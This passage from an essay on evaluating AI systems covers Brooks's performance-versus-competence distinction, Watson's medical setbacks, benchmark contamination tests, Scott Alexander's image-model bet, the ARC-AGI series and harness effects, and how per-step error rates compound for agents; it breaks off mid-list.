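Even an honest demo tends to make viewers expect too much. Rodney Brooks has explained this the same way since at least 2015, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015). He distinguishes performance, which is what a system did on a particular task, from competence, which is the wider set of things it can do. We constantly guess people's competence from their performance, and usually guess well. If a stranger gives us clear directions in a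 foreign city, we assume they can also explain how to pay on the bus.

We can judge a person's wider competence from one performance because related abilities tend to come together in people. Someone who can direct you across a city has probably lived there and taken the bus. A machine may have one ability without any of those that usually come with it. Brooks (2017) gives the example of software that correctly labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who said this would also know the shape of a Frisbee, roughly how far people can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play, but the labelling software of 2017 couldn't answer any questions at all.

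Current chatbots answer Brooks's Frisbee questions easily, but his method still works. After watching a system perform a task, an evaluator can list what else a person who could do that task would know or be able to do, then test the system on each item separately. The results may show whether the system is narrower than it looked.

Language makes the mistake harder to avoid. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks compares language models to a fast talker who convinces people there is more to them than there is. Most people who write fluently about a subject know something about it, so readers take fluency as a sign of knowledge. Brooks had tested this himself, as he recounts in his March 2023 essay *What Will Transformers Transform?*, by asking ChatGPT how to make an old program of his run on a newer type of Mac. It gave a perfect explanation for the older type,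 which he already knew, and presented it as the answer for the newer one. A reader without his experience might have thought the answer was correct.

The ELIZA effect is a related tendency to believe that a program understands us because its replies sound human. It is named after ELIZA, a chatbot whose users confided in it even after its inventor told them it understood nothing. ELIZA looked for key words in what the user typed, swapped "I" for "you" and "my" for "your", and put the result into a stock phrase. If it found none, it gave a vague reply, such as a request to go on.

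The reaction of ELIZA's users suggests that warning people does little to protect them from the effect. It is safer to decide what will count as a correct answer before seeing any answers, and to have someone mark them without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them.

### Brooks's list of earlier booms

In his March 2023 essay, Brooks listed the AI technologies he remembered people hailing as signs that human-level intelligence was near. The list has 24 entries before it reaches image generators and language models, starting with the computers of the 1960s. They include chess programs, logic-based reasoning, fuzzy logic, three rounds of self-driving cars and three of neural networks. Revolutionising medicine appears twice, first for expert systems, which followed hand-written rules, and later for IBM's Watson.

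Brooks thought that none of the 24 lived up to its early hype, but that almost every one had a lasting effect in a form people hadn't expected. His list of overhyped technologies includes deep learning, the method behind AlexNet, even though it changed computing. The list is therefore strong evidence against forecasts of imminent human-level AI, but it isn't evidence that a new method will have no lasting effect. He didn't go through the lasting effects entry by entry, so his claim about them is harder to check.

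### Watson in medicine

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy! in February 2011. Judged by most of the questions above, it was a good demo. The show's writers supplied the clues, the matches were on national television, and nobody could help Watson during play. Viewers even saw it make an embarrassing mistake, answering "Toronto" to a clue about American cities. Watson's performance was real, but people were wrong about what would follow from it.

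For each clue, Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each and pressed its buzzer only if its confidence was high enough. This suited the quiz because each clue has a short, known answer, and IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. They also had many thousands of old clues to practise on. In cancer care, by contrast, doctors may disagree about the right treatment, the outcome may take years to appear, and the relevant facts are scattered through untidy medical notes. Patients also still need treatment when the system is unsure, so it can't just pass as it could on a quiz clue.

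IBM soon began working with leading hospitals. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and then put it on hold without using it to treat patients. The university auditors who reported this examined contracts and spending, and said they were not judging how well the software worked.

A second product, Watson for Oncology, did reach hospitals in several countries. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York trained it, largely on invented patients whose treatment they had chosen. In 2018 the health news site STAT published internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. The recommendations came from testing, and no evidence emerged that they had harmed a patient.

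Some published results looked better. At a hospital group in India, Watson's advice matched that of a panel of specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with it only about 33% of the time and dropped it, according to STAT. The difference may partly reflect different cancers and local habits, and agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients live longer. Still, the gap shows that success at one hospital was a poor guide to success at the next. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared.

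The quiz tested whether Watson could find a known fact from an oddly worded clue. In 2011, anyone could have asked for a comparable test on real patient records, with doctors outside the project deciding the correct treatments beforehand. Such a test would have been slow and expensive, but it would have cost much less than $62 million.

### Voice assistants and early chatbots

Apple put its assistant Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, and Amazon followed with Alexa in 2014. Their speech recognition improved greatly over these years, thanks to the deep networks that had already reduced errors by 2012. The assistants then used older methods to handle the text. They matched it to one of a fixed set of requests, such as "play music" or "set a timer", picked out details like the song's name, and ran code that programmers had written for that request.

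Alexa recognised a list of commands, with some freedom in the wording, and each addition to the list required more programming. A user who heard it respond correctly to a spoken sentence in a natural voice could easily imagine that it understood English. Amazon invited other companies to add functions, and they built more than 100,000, but most people kept to music, timers and the weather.

In 2016 the excitement moved to text, and Facebook opened Messenger to chatbots. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that people would order flowers by messaging a company instead of phoning. By early 2017, according to the technology publication The Information, the bots could handle only about 30% of requests without a human stepping in.

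The most striking demo of the period was of Google Duplex. In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a recording in which the assistant phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment, saying "um" and "mm-hmm" along the way. The audience couldn't know how many calls Google had recorded. A year later, Google told The New York Times that people started about a quarter of the calls made through the service, and stepped in on about 15% of those that the software started. The software therefore completed about 64% of calls alone, which was impressive for 2019 but far less than the recording suggested.

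Voice assistants have lasted, and Amazon said in 2025 that 600 million Alexa devices were in use. Brooks thinks systems like these succeed because people adapt to them, learning how to phrase a request for each device, much as they learn to write a good search query. A demo hides this adaptation if the presenter has already learned how to phrase the requests.

These assistants were a poor precedent for judging ChatGPT in 2022 in one respect, because their range was limited by programmers having to add every function, and a language model had removed that limit. They were a better guide to the gap between an impressive exchange and a service that works without supervision.

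### Brooks's doubt about himself

Brooks also considered whether he was making the opposite mistake. He quoted Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that people first overrate a remarkable new subject and then, once disappointed, undervalue it. He reasoned that he would have been right to discount the earlier hype cycles, but might now be "just pattern matching". He wondered whether he was a "grumpy old guy who thinks he's seen it all", and left the question for later events to settle.

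His worry can be expressed with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance after a run of failures. The rule adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. After 24 booms that failed to bring human-level AI, it gives the next one a chance of 1 in 26, or about 4%, which is low but well above zero. The rule also treats booms as independent trials with the same chance of success, whereas later methods build on earlier ones and run on far more powerful computers. The record of past booms is a reason to start out sceptical, but evidence about the new system should be able to change that view.

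### What a failed prompt shows

The same arithmetic of selection applies to failures. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has an 88% chance of failing at least once in twenty tries, so a critic can usually find a failure to post. A longer run of failures on the same task is better evidence. The table gives the highest success rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still plausible |
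|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

Adamczewski and Bloom made about three attempts at each of the 56 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra repeatedly failed to resolve. That is weak evidence that the model would keep failing on any particular one. It resolved two other conjectures in only one attempt out of three, and someone who had tried either of them just once would probably have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

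Repeating a bad prompt a hundred times doesn't help much either, because the prompt may be the problem. The independent writer Gwern Branwen wrote of GPT-3 in 2020 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." GPT-3 had learned to continue text of every kind, including jokes, nonsense and bad schoolwork. A wrong answer might therefore mean that the model lacked the knowledge, or that the prompt looked like the start of a text in which a wrong answer would be normal.

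That summer the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes his foot had, and it answered two. Lacker's prompt contained only sensible questions with straight answers, and GPT-3 continued in the same style, so its answer didn't prove that it couldn't tell sense from nonsense. Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, added an instruction to answer nonsense with "yo be real", along with some examples. GPT-3 then used the phrase for silly questions and answered ordinary ones normally. Cammarata posted a small selection of results, which couldn't show how often this worked. But unless luck was a likely explanation, they were enough to show that GPT-3 had some ability to tell silly questions from ordinary ones.

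Chen's post on Gemini contains a similar case. Gemini described a picture of a fist alone as someone knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when it was shown a flat hand, a fist and two extended fingers together, with the hint that it was a game.

Letting a model reason step by step can matter even more than giving it context. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 a set of arithmetic word problems, and it got 17.7% right. With the words "Let's think step by step" added, the same model got 78.7% right. Anyone who tested it only without those words would have badly underestimated it, and repeating the test would not have revealed the mistake.

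Tools that let a model run a calculation or look up a fact can also help, but they don't always. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models a library of 476,000 mathematics papers and the ability to delegate work, but neither had made a difference in an earlier test on other conjectures. The required format can also hide a model's ability. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into a form that a computer can check, so the four scores of zero may understate those models' mathematical ability.

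But "you prompted it wrong" can become an excuse for any failure. A helpful hint may also give away part of the answer, as "it's a game" did for Gemini. In a fair test, the system's defender can adjust the prompt on one batch of problems, but must then keep the wording fixed for a new batch, and only the new batch is scored. The defender should also record how long the adjusting took. If an ability appears only after an expert has spent a day on the prompt, it exists, but most customers can't use it until someone builds that work into the product.

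## Testing a model on problems it cannot have memorised

A set of problems is a fair test only if the model was not trained on them. Language models learn from a large share of the public web, which includes old exam papers, programming puzzles with their solutions and many of the benchmarks researchers use to score models. Contamination, the presence of test problems or near copies of them in a model's training data, inflates the model's score by an unknown amount, because a recalled answer earns the same mark as one the model worked out.

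Exams written for people can mislead even without contamination. As with Brooks's Frisbee example, a model can pass a bar exam but lack the other skills that people who pass usually have.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". That ranking is disputed, but few doubt that the model passed. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400, and Tech Brew (2024) gives 297, which is enough to pass in every jurisdiction.

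Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for GPT-4's reported percentile in OpenAI's technical report. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. The team that ran the simulation had mentioned the figure in a footnote to a draft, citing a chart from "a recent exam administration". In a chart from Illinois for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score lower. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

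Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People sitting it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th (48th in the paper's abstract) | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. The original researchers reject the lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Still, a February chart is the wrong comparison for a claim about test-takers in general. The last row is the closest match for a claim about lawyers, and the essay column matters most because lawyers write for a living. That column is also the least certain, because Martínez found problems with how the original team had graded the essays. When he repeated the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 got the same score.

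None of this shows that GPT-4 had seen the questions. OpenAI had checked for that by searching the training data for three 50-character snippets from each exam question, a method that misses reworded copies. Martínez's more basic objection is that people take the exam without their books, while a model trained on a large amount of legal writing in effect takes it "open-book".

### Coding problems on either side of the cutoff

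Coding problems gave clearer evidence of memorisation. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, and the website Codeforces regularly publishes new programming contests, so similar problems exist from before and after that date. Soon after the launch, the engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the date made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the older problems would be about 1 in 185,000.

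Narayanan and Kapoor checked whether the recent problems were simply harder by testing GPT-4 on easy problems from throughout 2021. It regularly solved those published before 5 September and none of those published after 12 September. A difference in difficulty would not explain such a sudden drop in the week GPT-4's training data ended. Given only the title of an old problem, GPT-4 could also produce a link to its contest, with the round number off by one.

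This was good evidence about GPT-4 but a poor basis for forecasting its successors. By 2025, reasoning models could solve new contest problems far harder than these. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists a perfect score at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest, whose organisers write new problems for each event.

### New problems, altered problems and changed rules

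A cutoff test needs a steady supply of dated problems, and a company may not say exactly when its training data ends. Researchers have tried three other methods. The first two start from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 primary-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

The most direct remedy is to write new test problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI paid people to write about 1,200 problems in the style of GSM8K without help from a language model. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private. To check that it was no harder than GSM8K, they gave both sets to people who had seen neither. These people solved about four problems in 15 minutes from either set.

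In the first version of the paper, models scored up to 13 percentage points lower on the new problems, a figure the team later revised to 8. The Phi and Mistral models lost accuracy at nearly every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little or none. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word also tended to lose more, which suggests memorisation. One Phi model lost nearly ten points but still solved about two thirds of the new problems, so it was not relying on memorisation alone.

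Rewriting a test is expensive, and the new problems have to stay private so that models cannot memorise them. Matching the original test's difficulty is also hard. For example, most of the apparent drop in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test came from slightly less clear photographs. Even a perfectly matched test only measures whether a model can handle more problems of the same kind.

Altering existing problems takes less work. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled each one in 50 ways. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on every version. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 94.9%, while the most affected model's fell by 9.2 percentage points.

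A second change, adding a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, lowered scores more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. Losses ranged from 17.5 points for the reasoning model o1-preview to 65.7 for a small Phi model.

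Changing the names and numbers tests whether a model has memorised an answer, although larger numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Adding an irrelevant remark tests whether it can ignore a distraction. Exam writers rarely include irrelevant facts, so a model or a schoolchild might reasonably use every number. The team didn't give the altered problems to people, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in accuracy is specific to models.

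The third remedy keeps the task and changes its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) altered an assumption behind each of 11 familiar tasks. Models had to add in base nine, write code in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, 7 + 2 is 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is also 10, so the answer is 100. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out, but having memorised that 27 + 62 is 89 doesn't help.

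A model might fail simply because it didn't understand the new rule, so the team tested this separately with easier questions. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did much worse under the changed rules than under the original ones. It mostly did better than guessing, though, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers.

A changed-rule test comes closest to measuring whether an ability extends beyond familiar cases. But people also find base nine harder than base ten, because they have practised base ten all their lives. A gap between a model's scores in the two bases therefore shows that practice matters, but we can call it a machine's failing only if we know how large the gap is for people who have as much time as they want.

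By 2025, the leading models' scores on any version of the primary-school sums were too similar to distinguish them, so researchers used harder new problems, such as those from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Unsolved conjectures are a stricter test, since a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has published. The main tests with unfamiliar rules are the ARC-AGI series, and models did badly on its newest version until the summer of 2026.

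### Scott Alexander's bet

A forecaster can also guard against hindsight by fixing the test years in advance. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a $100 bet with a commenter called Vitor. OpenAI's newly released DALL·E 2 was bad at compositionality, which is putting the parts of a picture together as the description says. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this, while Vitor thought the problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

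Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best image model these five requests:

- a stained-glass picture of a raven with a key in its mouth, perched on the shoulder of a woman in a library
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
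- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten pictures for each of five requests. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the requests, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, saying that Google's Imagen had got the cat, llama and basketball pictures right. His readers objected, so Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked his staff to judge. They accepted only the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the basketball picture showed an orange ball but no clearly recognisable farmer or cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim.

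| Scene | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL·E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cat in top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama with bell | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fox with lipstick | No | No | No | Yes |
| Farmer with ball | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge | Surge AI | Surge AI | Alexander | Alexander and Branwen |

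The words "correct in every particular" had seemed strict enough in 2022, but nobody had agreed what would count as red. Even in the final round, Branwen had to judge whether a ball was red, and counted it because the whole picture had a yellow tint. In late 2024 a forum post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave a different set of its pictures three.

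The rule was also generous, because only the best of ten pictures counted for each request. A model that got each picture right just one time in ten would have a 65% chance of at least one good picture in ten, and a 77% chance of managing that for three or more of the five requests, which was enough to win. Vitor later said in a comment on Marcus's newsletter that judging only the best picture had made the bet too easy, and that he had realised this soon after agreeing to it. This did not affect the result, because GPT-4o got all five right on the first try.

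Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but not that image models had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), he pointed out that the five requests had been public for three years, so the training data could have included them, along with pictures that companies had commissioned to fix this weakness. He then asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

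Marcus is right that a published prompt is a weak test, but his own results suggest that memorisation wasn't the main reason for GPT-4o's success. He reports that it correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. This was the same kind of scene as Alexander's five but was not one of them. Marcus's stage scene is harder because it has more objects and includes body parts unlike those in nearly every picture of a dog or a bear. Four failures in a row are also compatible with a success rate of up to about 53%. The tests suggest that GPT-4o could draw new scenes of similar difficulty but failed on more complicated ones. When Alexander added a newspaper headline and several more details to the fox scene, GPT-4o also got some of them wrong.

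So Alexander was right about the date, and Vitor's claim that the task needed something like human intelligence looks wrong, unless the bet failed to capture what he meant. Marcus predicts that easy counterexamples will still exist at the end of 2027, but that forecast needs terms, such as who looks for them and for how long. A better bet would describe the kind of scene in advance but leave the exact wording until the deadline, so that no company could prepare for it. It would also require most of the ten pictures to be right and include a few sample judgements on borderline cases.

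### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles designed to resist memorisation, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling in enclosed shapes. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The official scores come from puzzles that Chollet kept private.

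Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the problems, although *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) calculates that a brute-force search through combinations of simple operations could have reached 49% that year. The best score was still 33% at the start of 2024, and rose to 55.5% by the end of that year's contest. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% at its most expensive setting.

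Larger models alone had made little difference. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that answer without first reasoning still do badly on these puzzles. Reasoning models also made Epoch AI's capability index rise faster, so ARC-AGI-1 and the index detected the same change in different ways.

The foundation, which Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but people take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, instead of 30. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved in two attempts or fewer. The winning entry in that year's contest scored 24%, and in December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%.

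By then the foundation suspected a subtler kind of contamination. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, and a public colour code assigns a colour to each number. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its instructions didn't mention ARC or the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

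That doesn't mean Gemini had seen the private puzzles. Chollet's team describes how a company could do well without seeing them. It could ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the solutions by computer, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few private puzzles would be unfamiliar. The team believes something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, but can't say how much it raised the scores. Keeping the answers secret is therefore not enough if the secret problems closely resemble the public ones.

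Less than two years after ARC-AGI-2 was released, four teams passed the 85% needed for the contest's top prize. The results, published on 4 December 2026, gave the winning score as 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). These entries ran offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a freely available language model, and attributes this to many small improvements in design and training. A far smaller model, trained from scratch with 76 million weights, slightly more than AlexNet had, reached 35.69%.

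### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the setup

The third version, from March 2026, replaced the still puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win across six or more levels. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects. They also checked whether two games were too alike by looking for a single program that could solve both. If it was much shorter than two separate programs, the games were probably too alike.

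The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also new to the game. A system gets 100% only if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so trying everything lowers the score. People solved all the games. The best AI score at launch was 0.51%, and two newer models tested that spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%, The Decoder reported.

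In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. That month *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported about 99% on the public games using models already on the market. The team had changed only the harness, the software that shows a model the game, stores its notes and passes on its moves. Their harness made the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened, and use it to plan. The 99% is probably too high an estimate for unseen games, because the team had the public games available when they built the harness. They also reran low-scoring games with another model or setting and kept the better result. But the gap between 7.78% and 99% is too large for these two advantages to explain all of it.

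OpenAI found a simpler cause in the official harness, which discarded a model's private reasoning after each move and kept only the notes the model wrote down. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed long histories instead, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

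ARC Prize has since published scores from both kinds of harness on non-public games. The provider's version uses the memory features that the model's maker supplies.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

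The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest come from Faisal. The ranking also depends on the harness, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one.

Because of the 99.9% score, OpenAI announced the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can learn whatever a person can. The Next Web's headline objection, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The provider's harness doesn't tell the model anything about the games. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, as every human player could. Across all levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the provider's harness and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one. This suggests that the standard harness was mainly limiting the model's memory. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep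 the standard harness, since only a common setup allows a fair comparison between companies. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions.

Scores on the older puzzles also depended on the setup. In 2025 a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Reports of a score should therefore state the harness and the cost. Someone choosing a model for work should test it in the harness they will use, because a lead under other conditions may not carry over.

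### When each version falls

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before models beat it, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 20 months. ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months before a model using a provider's harness beat it. One explanation is that companies got better at preparing for a known test. Evidence from the first two versions supports this, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much its models had practised on games like those in the third. Practice alone can't easily explain why GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, or why its notes contain a shorthand it made up for each game's objects and rules. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after learning to win, and acknowledges that this was wrong.

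The other explanation is that each version measured a real ability that models lacked at the time and then acquired. On this reading, a test can be useful even if it later becomes too easy. The low scores of spring 2026 correctly showed that models were bad at unfamiliar games under the standard conditions, but they were a poor guide to how long this weakness would last, or even to what the same models could do with a better memory.

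ARC Prize does not treat the result as proof of AGI, because its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world. In December 2024 Chollet proposed a broader criterion, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. No single benchmark can show that this has happened, since someone may always think of another task, but how hard it is to find one gives some indication of progress. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas. Most people would find that hard too, so the designers may be running short of puzzles that people can solve and AI can't.

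## Measuring reliability against the errors a use can tolerate

A model can pass every test on new problems and still be unsuitable for a job, because tests of ability rarely measure how often it fails in ordinary use or how much harm each failure does. That harm depends on the use, so a failure rate that is acceptable to one customer can be seriously harmful to another.

Evans made this point in December 2022 with two kinds of request. If you ask for a scene from *Alien* as directed by Wes Anderson and get a 92% accurate result, you won't complain that Sigourney Weaver has the wrong hair. If you ask for a contract or some JavaScript, a 98% accurate result may be useless, because the other 2% can break the whole thing. Some requests have no wrong answer, some allow a roughly right answer, and some need an exactly right one.

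Evans's percentages measure how much of a single output is right, which is easily confused with how often the whole output is right. A seller who advertises "98% accuracy" could mean either. A tool that gets 98% of every contract right may never produce a usable contract, whereas a tool that gets 98 contracts in 100 entirely right fails on only two, though nobody knows in advance which two.

### Setting the required success rate

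It helps to define the use narrowly. "Customer service" is too broad, while "drafting replies that a clerk reads before sending" is narrow enough. The required success rate then follows from estimates of how much harm a wrong output would do, who would notice it, and when.

Suppose a correct answer is worth V, an unnoticed error costs C, and the tool is right with probability p. Using its answers unchecked pays off if pV is greater than (1 − p)C, which means p must exceed C / (V + C). If a correct answer is worth $10, the thresholds are:

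| Cost of an unnoticed error | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $1 | 9% |
| $10 | 50% |
| $490 | 98% |
| $10,000 | 99.9% |

Now suppose a clerk checks every answer for $4, catches all the errors and does the job the old way when the tool is wrong. The tool then pays off if 10p is greater than 4, which means it must be right more than 40% of the time. This threshold stays the same however expensive an unnoticed error would be, so adding a good check can be worth more than switching to a much better model.

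In *Unbundling AI*, written a year after his first essay, Evans returned to the faulty biography ChatGPT had written of him. It was useless to a stranger who wanted to know which university he had attended, but it would have been perfect for a novelist inventing a character. It was also a helpful first draft for Evans himself, who could spot and fix the mistakes.

Here is the procedure applied to four possible uses of AI:

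| Use | Cost of an error | Who would notice | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas for an advertisement | A wasted minute | The person who asked, at once | One good idea in ten may be enough |
| Code that automatic tests will check | Time spent fixing it | The tests, if they cover the fault | Moderate |
| Refunds paid without review | Lost money or an angry customer | The customer, but perhaps only if underpaid | At least as high as the present staff's |
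| Driving with nobody at the wheel | Possibly a death | Everyone, too late | Extremely high |

People who follow this procedure most often go wrong by assuming that the checker catches every error. Checking a legal summary properly may take as long as writing one, and people pay less attention to a tool that is nearly always right. In the refund example, customers who receive too much money may keep quiet, so a count of complaints would miss those errors.

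### How errors add up over many steps

A high success rate on each step can still give a poor result over a long task. This matters most for AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. If a task has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

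This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose that the agent gets every step right in nine tasks out of ten, but gets each step right only 80% of the time in the tenth. The average step still succeeds 98% of the time, but the agent now completes about 90% of its tasks instead of 36%. Because the same step success rate can produce such different results, finding out how often an agent completes whole tasks requires running whole tasks and counting the successes.

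The 36% figure also assumes that no error is corrected. Programmers run their code, read the error message and try again, and an agent can do the same. The next table assumes the agent gets one more try, also with a 98% chance of success, whenever a check catches a mistake.

| Share of mistakes the check catches | Chance of completing all 50 steps correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 60% |
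| 90% | 89% |
| 99% | 97% |

A check works best when its mistakes have different causes from the agent's. A second copy of the same model may misread the same sentence in the same way, and retrying doesn't help if the agent just repeats its error. The check also has to come before the damage, because an agent can rewrite a bad paragraph but may not be able to recover a payment or a deleted file.

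### How many trials a claim needs

The arithmetic for a run of failed prompts also applies to a run of successes. A system that fails about 14% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 20 independent trials, so 20 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
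| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

When no trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials approximates the highest plausible failure rate. With one failure in 20 trials, the failure rate could be as high as about 22%, and supporting the claim of "below 1%" would take 473 trials instead of 299.

None of this works if someone has hand-picked the trials, as the makers of a demo usually have. The cases should be a random sample of the work you want done, and all different, because 300 runs of a single invoice mainly show how the system handles that invoice.

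### Four kinds of reliability

Two agents with the same success rate can also differ in ways that matter to users. One may fail on the same tasks every time, while the other fails at random. Users can learn not to give the first agent those tasks, but they would have to check everything the second one does.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to measure these differences. The Princeton team divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them:

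- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and whether it takes a similar route at a similar cost.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy survives when someone rewords the request, changes the format of the data or makes a tool fail.
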